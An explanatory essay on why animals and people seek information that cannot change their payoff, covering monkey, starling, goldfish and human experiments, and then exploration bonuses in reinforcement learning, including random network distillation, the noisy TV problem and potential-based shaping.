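Experimenters can't tell an animal that an outcome is already fixed, so it has to learn this over many trials. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, trained two rhesus macaques to choose between two coloured targets by looking at one. A few seconds later, the monkey received a large or small amount of water, with equal probability whichever target it had chosen. After one colour, a shape appeared that showed how much water was coming, while after the other, the computer picked the shape at random. Within a few days, one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other monkey almost every time.

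The monkeys might still have used the information to get their mouths ready and enjoy the water more. To rule this out, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka added a second shape to every trial, which always showed the amount well before the water arrived. Whichever target it chose, the monkey now had time to prepare, and its choice affected only whether it knew immediately or after a delay. Both monkeys still clearly preferred to know immediately. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the two colours, the monkeys changed their choices to match.

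Of the animal experiments, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's comes closest to varying only the time at which the animal learns the outcome. They also recorded from 47 midbrain cells that they took to be dopamine neurons, and found that the neurons that responded to the prospect of more water also responded to the prospect of information.

In a later version, the monkeys could choose among targets that led to an informative shape every time, half the time or never. They preferred targets that did so more often, according to *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*.

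### Birds that give up food

The two monkeys in the 2009 experiment lost no water by choosing to know, but pigeons will choose information even when it means getting less food. The psychologist Thomas Zentall and his collaborators found that pigeons would choose an option with a 20% chance of food over one with a 50% chance if the 20% option immediately showed them whether food was coming.

Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, gave starlings the same choice. The bird pecked one of two keys and then waited ten seconds. After the informative key, one colour meant that food would come and another meant that it would not. After the other key, the colours did not predict whether food would come, and it came half the time. Nothing the bird did during the wait could change the outcome.

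The experimenters then made the informative key pay less and less. The results for six birds were as follows.

| Chance of food on the informative key | How often the birds chose it | Food lost, compared with always choosing the 50% key |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% | 60% |
| 15% | nearly always | 70% |
| 10% | nearly always | 80% |
| 5% | about 75% | about 67.5% |

At 5% the birds varied so much that their average did not differ significantly from an even split. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) later described this as a significant preference in *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, but the original analysis does not support that. The result at 10% is more reliable. When the informative key never led to food, the starlings switched to the other key.

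The birds understood what the colours meant. When they could choose between the colours directly, they usually chose certain food over a 50% chance of food, and almost always chose a 50% chance over no food.

In a further experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues moved the informative colour to the end of the ten-second wait. A new group of starlings chose the 50% key almost every time. The informative key's signal still predicted the outcome perfectly, but it came too late to shorten the birds' uncertainty, and they would not give up food for it.

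Other animals also give up some reward for information they cannot use, although less. Rats will sacrifice at least 20% of their potential reward, according to *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information*. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* reports that pigeons have also preferred an option with a signal that gave two pellets on average to one that always gave three. *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* reports that rhesus macaques and human gamblers also take a poorer option because it comes with a signal.

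Even pigeons value information only up to a point. In *Hungry pigeons prefer sooner rare food over later likely food*, birds could choose to get food sooner, to get it with a higher probability, or to learn sooner whether it was coming. When hungry, they preferred getting food sooner to either alternative, and were indifferent between better odds and earlier information. After the experimenters fed them, they were indifferent among all three.

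### Fish that do not seem to care

*To know or not to know?*, a review of the animal experiments, finds robust preferences for unusable information in monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings, all of which are mammals or birds. Ajuwon and colleagues gave the task to eight goldfish, which chose by swimming to one side of a tank or the other. Both sides gave food half the time after a five-second wait, so choosing the informative side did not reduce the food a fish could expect. Over 30 days and more than 500 choices each, the fish developed no preference for the informative side. When only one side was available, they swam more slowly to the informative side than to the other.

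The goldfish had learned at least some of what the signals meant. They stayed near the food dispenser when food was certain or possible, and swam away when the signal meant that none was coming. But unlike the starlings, they did not prefer certain food to a 50% chance when they could choose between signals. Ajuwon and colleagues acknowledge that eight fish may be too few, and a five-second wait too short, for a preference to show. However, monkeys have shown a preference with similarly short waits, so the difference between species may be real.

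### What "useless" means in these experiments

In the lotteries, coin flips and feeding experiments, the information by design could not help subjects get a larger payoff. Good's theorem therefore cannot explain why they wanted it, at least for the choices they faced in those experiments.

The information might still be useful elsewhere, and the subjects may not have regarded it as useless. Bennett and colleagues could tell people that the results were fixed, but a starling has only its experience of the task and its habits from the wild, where a bird that knows its prey has escaped can stop chasing it and look for something else. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that such habits mislead starlings in the laboratory, because a bird that knows no food is coming still has to wait out the ten seconds there.

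## Is that information wanted for itself, or for how it makes one feel?

Even when information in an experiment can't affect the payoff, people may want it as a means to something else. Someone who learns early that she has won can spend the wait looking forward to the money. News can also end an unpleasant uncertainty, or make her feel surer of a decision she was going to make anyway. In each case she wants the information for how it makes her feel, so people who pay for information that can't affect their payoff don't necessarily want it for its own sake.

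People may also want information because they wrongly believe they can use it. *Paying for confidence* (Eliaz and Schotter, 2010) describes an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir in which students could get a large discount on a holiday if they paid before an important exam. Most preferred to give up the discount and decide once they knew how they had done, yet most later said they would have gone whether they passed or failed. A student who waits because she mistakenly thinks the result will help her decide wants it for instrumental reasons.

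### Looking forward to the money

In 2001 the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy proposed that people get pleasure and distress from what they expect to happen as well as from what happens, savouring a likely gain and dreading a likely loss.

Savouring alone does not give anyone a reason to seek news. Suppose a person in the lottery that pays 20 cents or nothing enjoys the wait in proportion to the amount she expects to win. She gets 10 units of enjoyment without news and either 20 or none with it, which still averages 10. Savouring gives her a reason to look only if good news adds more enjoyment than bad news takes away.

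*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* proposes that a signal that is better than expected boosts the enjoyment of waiting. If the boost doubled her enjoyment after good news, she would get 40 units or none, an average of 20, and would want to know. When the lottery can only lose her money, the same effect would make finding out worse for her on average, because bad news would double her dread while good news would only remove it.

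This explanation predicts that people will look for news of gains and avoid news of losses, and that a longer wait will strengthen both tendencies. *The non-unitary nature of information preference* (Liew, Embrey and Newell, 2023) reviews two earlier experiments that partly support it. Iigaya and colleagues found that the length of the wait predicted whether people chose early information, but the probability of winning did not. Charpentier and colleagues found that people sought information more as their chance of winning a dollar rose, and avoided it more as their chance of losing one rose.

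In Charpentier's task, a higher chance of winning a dollar also meant higher expected winnings. Liew and colleagues separated the two by giving 279 people gambles that were all worth 500 points on average, from a 1% chance of 50,000 points to a 99% chance of 505. Participants could find out the result immediately or keep it hidden for 20 seconds. They generally chose to find out more often as a gain became more likely. In matching gambles with losses, they generally chose to find out less often as a loss became more likely, though the pattern was less regular.

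Savouring and dread fit these averages, but people who often wanted to know about gains also tended to want to know about losses, with a correlation of 0.73. Something other than the pleasantness of the news seems to make some people want to know more often than others.

### Getting rid of uncertainty

Not knowing may itself be unpleasant, in which case people look in order to end the discomfort. Bennett and colleagues' first card experiment supports this idea. Discomfort would also explain why the length of the wait matters, since a longer wait prolongs it. Iigaya and colleagues' result therefore doesn't distinguish this explanation from savouring.

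Varying the probabilities is a better test. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. A gamble with a 50% chance of winning has an entropy of 1 bit, while one with a 1% or 99% chance has about 0.08 bits. Liew and colleagues' participants generally became keener to look as a gain became more likely, across the whole range of probabilities. If they had looked only to reduce entropy, they would have been keenest at 50% and least keen at the two extremes.

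Disliking uncertainty may be one of people's motives for looking, but it cannot be the only one, even if they mind being unsure about the number of points and not just about whether they have won. The typical spread of the result around its average is nearly 5,000 points for the 1% gamble and about 50 for the 99% gamble, so by this measure people should have looked less often as a gain became more likely.

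An experimenter can also set the two motives against each other by giving someone two prizes of uncertain size and letting her see only one in advance. She should look at the prize that varies more if she wants to know her total winnings as precisely as possible, but at the prize that is likely to be larger if she wants something to savour. People's choices differ a good deal, and many people respond to both considerations.

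### Feeling sure of a choice

Some information cannot change a decision but can make a person more confident that the decision is right. For example, a patient who has settled on an operation may still want another test. Eliaz and Schotter tested whether people would pay for this kind of confidence.

Experimenters hid $20 in one of two boxes, A or B, and participants had to choose a box. A coin flip selected one of two urns, and a ball drawn from that urn determined which box held the money. In one version, the first urn contained 100 balls marked A, and the second contained 60 marked A and 40 marked B, so box A was the better choice whichever urn the coin selected. For a fee, participants could learn which urn had been selected, and therefore whether box A had a 100% or a 60% chance of holding the prize.

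One group of 23 people could pay before choosing a box. A second group of 21 could also pay before choosing, but first had to say which box they would pick for each urn, which made it harder to overlook that the answer was always A. A third group, also of 21, could pay only after choosing.

| Fee | Paid before choosing | Paid after considering each case, before choosing | Paid after choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
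| $0.50 | 78% | 52% | 5% |
| $2 | 43% | 29% | 0% |
| $4 | 35% | 19% | 0% |

Some participants may have paid because they wrongly thought the information would help them choose, and thinking through each case corrected them, although with groups this small the drop in the share who paid, from 78% to 52%, could be chance. That mistake doesn't seem to explain why 11 people still paid 50 cents after thinking it through, since all of them had said they would choose A either way. In a questionnaire afterwards, one participant who had paid a fee described buying "a sense of security", however unnecessary.

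Eliaz and Schotter explain this by adding a term to expected payoff for how confident a person is when she chooses. If θ is her probability of winning and the prize is worth 1, then in a simple version of their model the choice is worth θ + θ², where θ² is the confidence term. Without information, θ is 0.8, so the choice is worth 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. With information, θ is 1 or 0.6 with equal probability, so the choice is worth 0.8 + (1 + 0.36)/2 = 1.48 on average, and she should be willing to pay a little for the information.

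The graph of the extra term bends upwards, as in Kreps and Porteus's theory, but Eliaz and Schotter apply the term only while the person is making a decision. They expect her to be indifferent to further information once she has chosen, so they take the third group's refusal to pay as evidence against an intrinsic preference for information.

That conclusion goes too far. Participants in the third group were about to find out whether they had won, so they had little reason to pay 50 cents to learn the urn first. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that these participants also had no time to savour or dread the result. When Eliaz and Schotter added a delay in a follow-up experiment, more people were willing to pay, although the increase was not statistically significant by the usual standards.

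Confidence also can't explain why people paid for information in Bennett and colleagues' card experiments or accepted heat to get it in the coin task, because they had no decision about the gamble to feel confident about. Confidence seems to be one reason people want useless information, but not the only one.

### Keeping some hope

Two pieces of information can remove the same amount of uncertainty but feel very different to receive. Masatlioglu and colleagues used this difference to test whether people care only about how much they learn.

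In their first experiment, 700 people each had a 50% chance of winning $10. The experimenter rolled a die in front of them to decide the result, then kept it hidden under a cup until the end of the session, about half an hour after they received a clue. Some participants chose between two clues. One had a one in four chance of showing that the participant had won, and otherwise lowered the chance of winning to one in three. The other had a one in four chance of showing that the participant had lost, and otherwise raised the chance of winning to two in three.

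The two clues leave a person equally uncertain on average, so someone who only wanted to know more would have no reason to prefer either. Yet 79% chose the positively skewed clue, which could confirm a win and would still leave some hope if the news was bad. Across this and similar comparisons in the first two experiments, between 67% and 81% preferred the positively skewed clue.

People also put a higher price on a clue that could confirm a win than on learning the result. Masatlioglu and colleagues asked participants how much money they would need to switch to the option they liked less. In the group that chose between learning the result and learning nothing, the result was worth 7.6 cents on average, counting the amounts as negative for people who preferred to learn nothing. In another group, the clue that could confirm a win was worth 24.2 cents. If people had only wanted to know whether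 they had won, a definite answer should have been worth more than a partial one.

In the second experiment, people who had chosen a definite answer over no answer then chose between a hopeful clue and a more informative one that wasn't skewed. About two thirds took the more informative clue.

Eliaz and Schotter had found what looks like the opposite preference. In a version of their experiment with three urns, 32 participants could pay to ask whether the computer had drawn from the best urn, the middle one or the worst one. The participants who paid asked about the worst urn most often. For example, when the chance that box A held the money ranged from 51% to 100% and the fee was 50 cents, 18 people paid and 13 of them asked about the worst urn.

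People may want to rule out the worst outcome when they are about to decide, but stay hopeful when they can only wait. But the experiments differed in other ways, and Masatlioglu and colleagues note that risk aversion could also have affected the choices in Eliaz and Schotter's experiment.

### Looking out of habit

Information is usually worth having, so people and animals may form a habit of seeking it that continues even when it can't help them. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested something similar for their starlings. Someone acting from habit doesn't have to expect to feel better or believe that the information will be useful this time.

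If the behaviour were a habit of this kind, it should weaken as people learned that the information did nothing for them. Eliaz and Schotter gave 24 new participants the same choice in each of 20 successive rounds: whether to pay 50 cents for the information. Half never paid. The others made 40 purchases in the first five rounds and 34 in the last five, and purchases did not decline significantly over the session. The participants in Bennett and colleagues' experiment did not lose interest either.

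Twenty rounds may be too few to break a lifelong habit. A better reason to doubt that habit explains the result is that people were selective. Almost everyone who could learn about the urn only after choosing a box declined to pay, although the question was the same. A habit could depend on context in this way, but then we would have to explain which contexts trigger it, and that explanation would start to rely on the other motives.

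Even if the habit explanation were right, it would not settle whether people want information for its own sake. A tendency people acquired because information is useful could now be an intrinsic desire, or a routine they follow without wanting anything.

### Answers that are neither good nor bad news

In most of the experiments so far, the information concerned money that participants hoped to win. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, also tested curiosity about facts that were neither good nor bad news. Their theory divides the desire for an answer into three parts:

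desire for the answer = instrumental value + curiosity + motivated attention.

Instrumental value is the gain from being able to act on the answer. Curiosity is the desire to close an information gap, which is a question that a person is aware of but can't answer with certainty. Motivated attention is the wish to think about pleasant things and not unpleasant ones. Motivated attention matters because news draws attention to its subject, so a person who learns that she has failed will think about the failure more than when she only suspected it.

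In the mathematical version, an open question lowers a person's utility by its entropy multiplied by the attention they are paying to it. Finding the answer removes that loss, so curiosity is never a reason to avoid looking. The theory predicts that people will be more curious about a question when it seems more important or is fresher in their minds.

Golman and colleagues tested these predictions in five online experiments with 2,361 participants in total. In the first, participants tried to solve picture puzzles and could win a $2 bonus by solving all three that counted. The last one was hard, and participants who failed it learned that they had missed the bonus and could then see the solution. To see it, they had to click "yes" ten times, but they weren't told how many clicks it would take.

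Of the 475 people who had failed the last puzzle, 93% clicked at least once, even though the solution could no longer win them the bonus. People persisted longer when the last puzzle had mattered more to winning it. Participants whose other two puzzles were easy had usually missed the bonus only because they failed the last one. They clicked 5.7 times on average, and 25% continued until they saw the solution. Participants whose other two puzzles were also hard had usually failed more than one. They clicked 4.3 times on average, and 14% saw the solution.

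In the second experiment, people had to click five times to see the solution. Among those who had failed the last puzzle, 64% of the people who could do this right away clicked all five times, compared with 38% of those who had to wait until the next day.

Savouring cannot explain why people wanted these solutions, because nothing good or bad was going to happen to them. Nor can a wish to feel confident in a choice, because they had no choice to make. A few may have hoped to get better at puzzles, but that would not explain why interest faded so much in a day.

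The experiments do not show whether people wanted the solution or wanted to stop being bothered by the question. Golman and colleagues call curiosity "an intrinsic desire for knowledge", but their formula represents it as the removal of something unpleasant. The formula could fit both a person who wanted the solution as an end and one who only wanted relief. Similarly, Marta might want to know what the second employer thought of her, or she might only want the unopened envelope to stop troubling her.

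### Refusing to look

Someone who wanted only to know should accept any free information and prefer more of it to less, but many people don't. In the five studies by Masatlioglu and colleagues, between 11% and 30% of participants turned down the most informative option.

One of these studies asked 626 people aged 40 or over about a hypothetical genetic test for the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Everyone carries two copies of the relevant gene, which has a protective variant that lowers the risk, a risky variant that raises it, and a neutral one. Of the participants, 28% said they would not take a test that identified both of their copies. Among those who refused, 19% would have taken a test that showed only whether they had the protective variant, but only 4% would have taken one that showed only whether they had the risky variant.

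The test was not real, so participants did not have to live with the result. Still, a plain desire to know can't explain why someone would refuse the full test but accept part of it. That choice makes sense if the person wants reassurance, or at least to avoid definite bad news.

Disliking uncertainty doesn't explain why people refuse information either, because it always gives them a reason to look. The upward bend in Kreps and Porteus's theory does too. If the graph bends downwards instead, a person should avoid early news whether she expects it to be good or bad. Golman and colleagues criticise many earlier models of avoidance for this prediction, because people are more selective. Investors, for example, check their portfolios more when markets are up than when they are down, a pattern known as the ostrich effect.

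Motivated attention can explain the difference. An investor who expects good news looks because she will enjoy thinking about it, while one who expects bad news avoids looking because it would make her think about it more. To test this, Golman and colleagues gave people an easy or a hard test of recognising emotions from faces, then showed each person two possible scores, one of which was their own. To find out which, they had to do a dull three-minute task for no pay. People were more willing to do the task when they expected good news.

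People who avoid information may still have an intrinsic desire for it. A person can want the truth for its own sake but want even more not to be miserable. Avoidance does show that feelings affect whether people look, so a desire to know can't be the whole explanation.

### How much room is left for information as an end

The lottery experiments provide little support for the idea that people want information for its own sake. Participants preferred early news about money, and often seem to have cared about how the news would feel. These choices may also have little to do with what people ordinarily call curiosity. Liew and colleagues gave their participants questionnaires on personality, curiosity, intolerance of uncertainty, obsessive-compulsive symptoms and general interest in information. The answers were at best weakly related to how often people chose to learn the results of the gambles.

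Liew and colleagues conclude that information preference is not a single trait. They describe earlier work by Jach and colleagues, who found that more curious and open people were more interested in information in trivia games, but did not find the same link for coin flips. Someone who reads encyclopedias for pleasure may not care whether she learns a lottery result now or in 20 seconds.

The puzzle experiments leave more room for the view that people want information for itself, since people wanted answers that were neither good nor bad news. A sceptic can reply that they only wanted relief, or the small pleasure of finding out. But someone who holds the view can ask why finding out was a pleasure. A football fan is delighted when her team wins because she wanted it to win, and she didn't want the win merely as a way to feel delighted. In the same way, the solution to a puzzle may please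 people because they wanted to know it.

This reply is much weaker for savouring. A person who enjoys knowing that she has won $10 is enjoying the prospect of the money, and she may not have wanted the knowledge for its own sake. The reply also doesn't explain why people would pay to feel confident. Even for puzzles, the pleasure might come first. People enjoy sweet food without having first wanted sweetness, and they may likewise enjoy answers first and then seek them for the enjoyment.

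We could separate these possibilities by offering someone a pill that made her stop caring about the question and gave her a feeling as pleasant as finding out. The pill would be as good as the answer if she wanted only the feeling, but not if she wanted to know. None of these experiments offered such a choice. The delay in the second puzzle experiment came closest, since a day's distraction may have had some of the pill's effect, but people can stop thinking about something they wanted for its own sake as easily as they can stop being bothered by a question.

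## What are exploration bonuses, and what are they for?

Psychologists have to infer what a person wants from a piece of information. The designers of a reinforcement learner write its reward themselves, and when they want it to explore, many of them add a bonus to the task reward:

total reward = task reward + η × bonus.

The weight η sets how much the bonus counts relative to the task reward. In most designs, a familiar event gives a smaller bonus than a new one.

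*Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) traces the idea back to AM, a program from 1976 that used rules of thumb about what was interesting to direct its search. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber published ways of giving reinforcement learners a form of curiosity, and Richard Sutton introduced the term "exploration bonus". Schmidhuber stressed that the mechanism that learns to pursue ordinary goals could also handle curiosity, without a separate one.

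### How designers calculate the bonus

The simplest bonus uses visit counts. If *n*(*s*) is the number of times the agent has been in state *s*, the bonus is

1/*n*(*s*) or 1/√*n*(*s*).

A fourth visit to a room then earns a quarter or a half of the bonus for the first visit. Counting visits works when there are few possible states. In a video game, almost every screen differs in some detail, so nearly every count would be 1. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) instead trains a model to estimate how likely each screen is, given what the agent has seen, and derives a "pseudo-count" from that estimate. A screen that closely resembles many earlier ones gets a high pseudo-count even if that exact screen is new.

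A second kind of bonus pays the agent for being wrong. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, had an agent predict what would follow each of its actions, and set

bonus = ½ ‖*ẑ* − *z*‖²,

where *z* is a list of numbers describing the next state, *ẑ* is the agent's prediction of that list, and the bars stand for the distance between the two. As the agent gets used to part of its environment, its predictions there improve and the bonus falls.

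If *z* were the raw picture, an agent watching leaves move in a breeze would keep making prediction errors and collecting the bonus, although the leaves don't matter to it. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to infer the agent's action from the states before and after it, and used the features this network learned as *z*. The leaves don't help identify the action, so the training doesn't push the network to represent them.

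Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a cheaper way to detect novelty. They set up a neural network *f* with random weights and never trained it, so its output for an observation *x* is an arbitrary list of numbers. They then trained a second network, *f̂*, to reproduce those numbers for everything the agent observed:

bonus = ‖*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖².

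The second network copies the first well on familiar observations and badly on new ones. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained it on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a few examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit the training set included, the smaller the network's error on new ones. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies the method by drawing the first network's output from a normal distribution, to make the bonus more consistent.

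Finally, designers can pay the agent for how much it learns. Suppose the agent gives each possible account *m* of its environment a probability *p*(*m*), and revises this to *p*′(*m*) after an observation. The information gain is

bonus = Σₘ *p*′(*m*) log [ *p*′(*m*) / *p*(*m*) ],

which is zero if the observation changes nothing and grows with the size of the revision. In the earlier lever problem, finding that the unknown lever pays 1, which had a probability of 0.3, is worth 1.74 bits, and finding that it pays nothing is worth 0.51, for an average of 0.88. A second pull gains nothing, because the agent already knows. *VIME* (2016) approximates this quantity for neural networks in simulated control tasks, and *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018), which builds on it, adds the approximation to the task reward with a weight η, as in the formula at the start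 of this section.

### What the designers wanted it for

Pathak and colleagues write that intrinsic rewards "become critical whenever extrinsic rewards are sparse". In one of their test environments, for example, the agent got a reward of 1 for finding a vest in a map of nine rooms and nothing for anything else. Even a perfect route from the farthest room took about 350 steps.

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* was the best-known case. The player climbs through rooms full of traps, and the rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. According to Burda and colleagues, an agent pressing buttons at random finds the key in the first room once in a few hundred thousand steps and gets out of the room once in a few million. With the random-network bonus, their agent averaged 8,152 points after training. The same learning algorithm averaged 2,497 without the bonus, and an average human player scores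 4,753. In 2018, the random-network bonus became the first method to beat the human average without copying expert players or reading the game's internal memory.

The bonus made little difference on *Gravitar* and *Solaris*, and on *Pitfall!* neither agent found any positive reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the last room of the first level is behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut to reach it. Even with the bonus, the agent rarely did this, because opening a door gave an immediate reward and the bonus for saving keys was too small.

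In a companion study, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) hope that such bonuses will "bridge the gaps between sparse extrinsic rewards". They put an agent in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end. Trained on that reward alone, the agent did not find the goal in any run. When they added a prediction-error bonus, it learned in most runs to reach the goal every time.

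So the designers mostly wanted the bonus to help the agent do its task. But Pathak and colleagues mention two other uses, gaining new knowledge and learning skills that may help later, and some designers have removed the task reward entirely.

### Agents with nothing but the bonus

The companion study trained agents in 54 environments with no task reward, and used the game score only afterwards, to measure how well the agents had played. The agents outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on which features they predicted.

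Their success at *Breakout*, in which a player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, is easy to explain in hindsight. The more bricks the agent knocks out, the more complicated the remaining pattern becomes and the harder it is to predict. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. So it learned to keep the ball in play, although it was not rewarded for points or survival. The experimenters had also removed the signal that marks the end of a game, because an agent can learn to play some games just by prolonging them.

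Another agent got through 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* When two bonus-driven agents played each other at *Pong*, their rallies grew so long that the game software broke down. In a few games, however, bonus-driven agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity suits most games because designers make them keep rewarding players with something new. If so, the results depend on the design of the games as much as on the bonus.

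An agent trained only on the random-network bonus found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* in one run. Its score rose as a by-product of finding new things, then became erratic because the agent stopped using objects that earned points once using them had become routine.

The bonus was still a means to an end in these experiments, which don't show that the designers had come to want curiosity for its own sake. Burda and colleagues say their wider goal is to let agents practise in environments where nobody has written a reward, so that they later do better on a new task that somebody cares about.

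### When a bonus helps and when it misleads

Lidayan and colleagues offer a general account of why bonuses work. They start from the Bayes-adaptive decision problem, where a learner's state combines its physical situation *s* with its history *h*. Let *V*(*s*, *h*) be the total reward that an ideal learner could expect from that point, and *h*₀ the history at the start, when it has learned nothing. Then

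*V*(*s*, *h*) = [ *V*(*s*, *h*) − *V*(*s*, *h*₀) ] + *V*(*s*, *h*₀).

The part in brackets is their measure of the value of information. The last term, which they call the value of opportunity, is how much it would be worth to be in that place without having learned anything.

In their caterpillar example, a weed offers a certain 21 a meal, while a bush has a one in ten chance of offering 150. With γ at 0.95, arriving at the bush is worth 637 before the caterpillar has tasted anything. All of this is value of opportunity. If the bush has food, the caterpillar's prospects are worth 3,000, so the information is worth 2,363. If the bush is empty, the caterpillar has to crawl back and its prospects are worth 394, so the information is worth −243. The average value of the information, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is about 18.

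Ordinary learning algorithms tend to miss this kind of value because they choose actions as though they had finished learning. A caterpillar using such an algorithm compares only fixed plans. Eating at the weed forever is worth 420 and eating at the bush forever is worth 280 on average, so it stays at the weed. Trying the bush and coming back if it is empty is worth 600, but the caterpillar never considers this plan because it depends on learning something along the way. A bonus for visiting new places could compensate for the value it overlooks.

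On this account, a bonus helps when it rises and falls with the true value of information or opportunity, and misleads the agent otherwise. Visit counts, prediction error and information gain are proxies for the value of information, while other additions to the reward are proxies for the value of opportunity. For example, designers may reward a ball-dribbling robot for being near the ball, because they know this is a good place to be and the robot hasn't learned that yet.

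The same addition to an agent's reward can help in one environment and do harm in another. Some designers penalise surprise, which makes sense for a driverless car that should avoid erratic vehicles. But if the measure of surprise also covers advertising screens, the car will make detours around Times Square. In a safe environment, a penalty for surprise can leave an agent staring at a wall instead of exploring.

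### The two levers again

The lever problem shows what a bonus has to do. One lever always gives a reward of 0.5, the other gives 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, and the agent has *N* pulls left. An agent that considers only the expected reward of its next pull compares 0.5 with 0.3 and never tries the unknown lever, even with a hundred pulls left.

Now suppose the agent gets a bonus of 0.15(*N* − 1) for its first pull of the unknown lever, which is the value of the information we calculated earlier. The agent compares 0.5 with 0.3 + 0.15(*N* − 1), so it explores only when *N* is 3 or more. It makes the same choices as an agent that plans all its pulls in advance, although it still looks only one pull ahead.

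The designer had to solve the problem to find this bonus, so for real tasks designers have to use one that is easier to compute. Suppose they add a fixed bonus of 0.3 for the first pull. The unknown lever then looks worth 0.6 whatever *N* is. This works for long runs, but the agent also explores with one or two pulls left, when it has too little time to use what it learns. An information-gain bonus would have the same problem here, because the first pull yields 0.88 bits on average however many pulls remain.

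A worse mistake is to give a bonus that never runs out. If the agent gets 0.6 for every pull of the unknown lever, it will keep pulling that lever even if it finds that the lever itself gives no reward. Each pull still brings 0 + 0.6, which is more than 0.5.

The table gives the average task reward each agent collects, leaving out the bonus.

| Pulls (*N*) | No bonus | 0.15(*N* − 1) for the first pull | 0.3 for the first pull | 0.6 for every pull |
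|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.15 | 6.15 | 3.00 |

With ten pulls, the fixed bonus does as well as the exact one, but the permanent bonus does worse than not exploring at all.

### The noisy TV problem

A prediction-error bonus can become a permanent bonus for pulling one lever, which no sensible designer would give on purpose. Suppose the worthless lever also shows a 0 or a 1 at random each time the agent pulls it. The best possible prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25. If the designers multiply that error by 2.4, the agent again gets a bonus of 0.6 per pull.

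An agent that gets a bonus for surprise will stay in front of a television showing random noise once it finds one, although it learns nothing there. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Pathak and colleagues credit the example to Schmidhuber.

This problem began as a thought experiment, but Burda and colleagues observed it in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through. The agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points, while the random-network agent averaged 8,152.

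In their companion study, Burda and colleagues put such a television in their nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became much slower, though in some long runs the agent still learned to reach the goal reliably. Using features that reflect the agent's own actions, as Pathak and colleagues had proposed, did not prevent the slowdown. Those features leave out changes unrelated to the agent's actions, such as leaves moving in a breeze, but here the agent's own action changed the channel.

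The random-network bonus usually avoids the trap because the agent only has to reproduce a fixed function of the picture in front of it, not predict what comes next. Any picture therefore becomes familiar after enough viewings. Lidayan and colleagues point out that a television with an endless supply of new pictures would still keep the agent watching.

Information gain deals with noise better. If an agent begins by thinking every bias of a coin equally likely, it gains about 0.28 bits of information from the first flip. After a hundred flips that came out about even, it gains only about 0.007 bits from the next, so the bonus fades. Burda and colleagues object that such measures take a lot of computing. Information-gain measures also don't distinguish useful facts from useless ones. An agent with this bonus will leave a screen of random noise but could spend a long time watching a television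 if it keeps learning things from it that are irrelevant to its task.

An agent may behave oddly even when its bonus works well. Once the random-network agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, or on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

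### Bonuses that leave the best behaviour unchanged

If the trouble is that the agent can keep collecting the bonus, the designers can make it pay back what it collects. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how in 1999. They give every state a score φ(*s*), called its potential, and pay the agent only for changes in the score. For a move from *s* to *s*′ the bonus is

γφ(*s*′) − φ(*s*).

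Suppose the score is the number of metres the agent has covered towards a goal, and γ is 1. Walking three metres forward earns 3 and walking back loses 3, so going round in circles earns nothing. If the designers instead rewarded the agent at every step for being near the goal, it might earn the most by waiting just outside the goal.

With γ below 1, the bonuses over a whole run add up to

(γφ₁ − φ₀) + γ(γφ₂ − φ₁) + γ²(γφ₃ − φ₂) + … = −φ₀.

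Every score except the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the first affects the total. The agent can't affect the score of the state it starts in, so the bonus subtracts the same amount from every policy's total, and whichever policy was best without the bonus is still best with it. Ng, Harada and Russell's result is known as potential-based shaping.

A score that depends only on where the agent is cannot reward learning, because the agent may learn something without moving. Lidayan and colleagues let the score depend on the agent's whole history, so it can rise when the agent tries something new. They prove two theorems about such bonuses.

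The first concerns meta-reinforcement learning, in which designers train an agent over many tasks so that it learns how to learn within a new one. A bonus that rewards changes in φ(*h*) never alters which way of learning is best. Only this form of bonus guarantees that, since any other makes a worse way of learning look better in some problem. The guarantee assumes that the bonus is used only in training and that the agent does not observe it. If the agent has a fixed number of steps, the designers also have to set φ(*h*) to zero at the last step.

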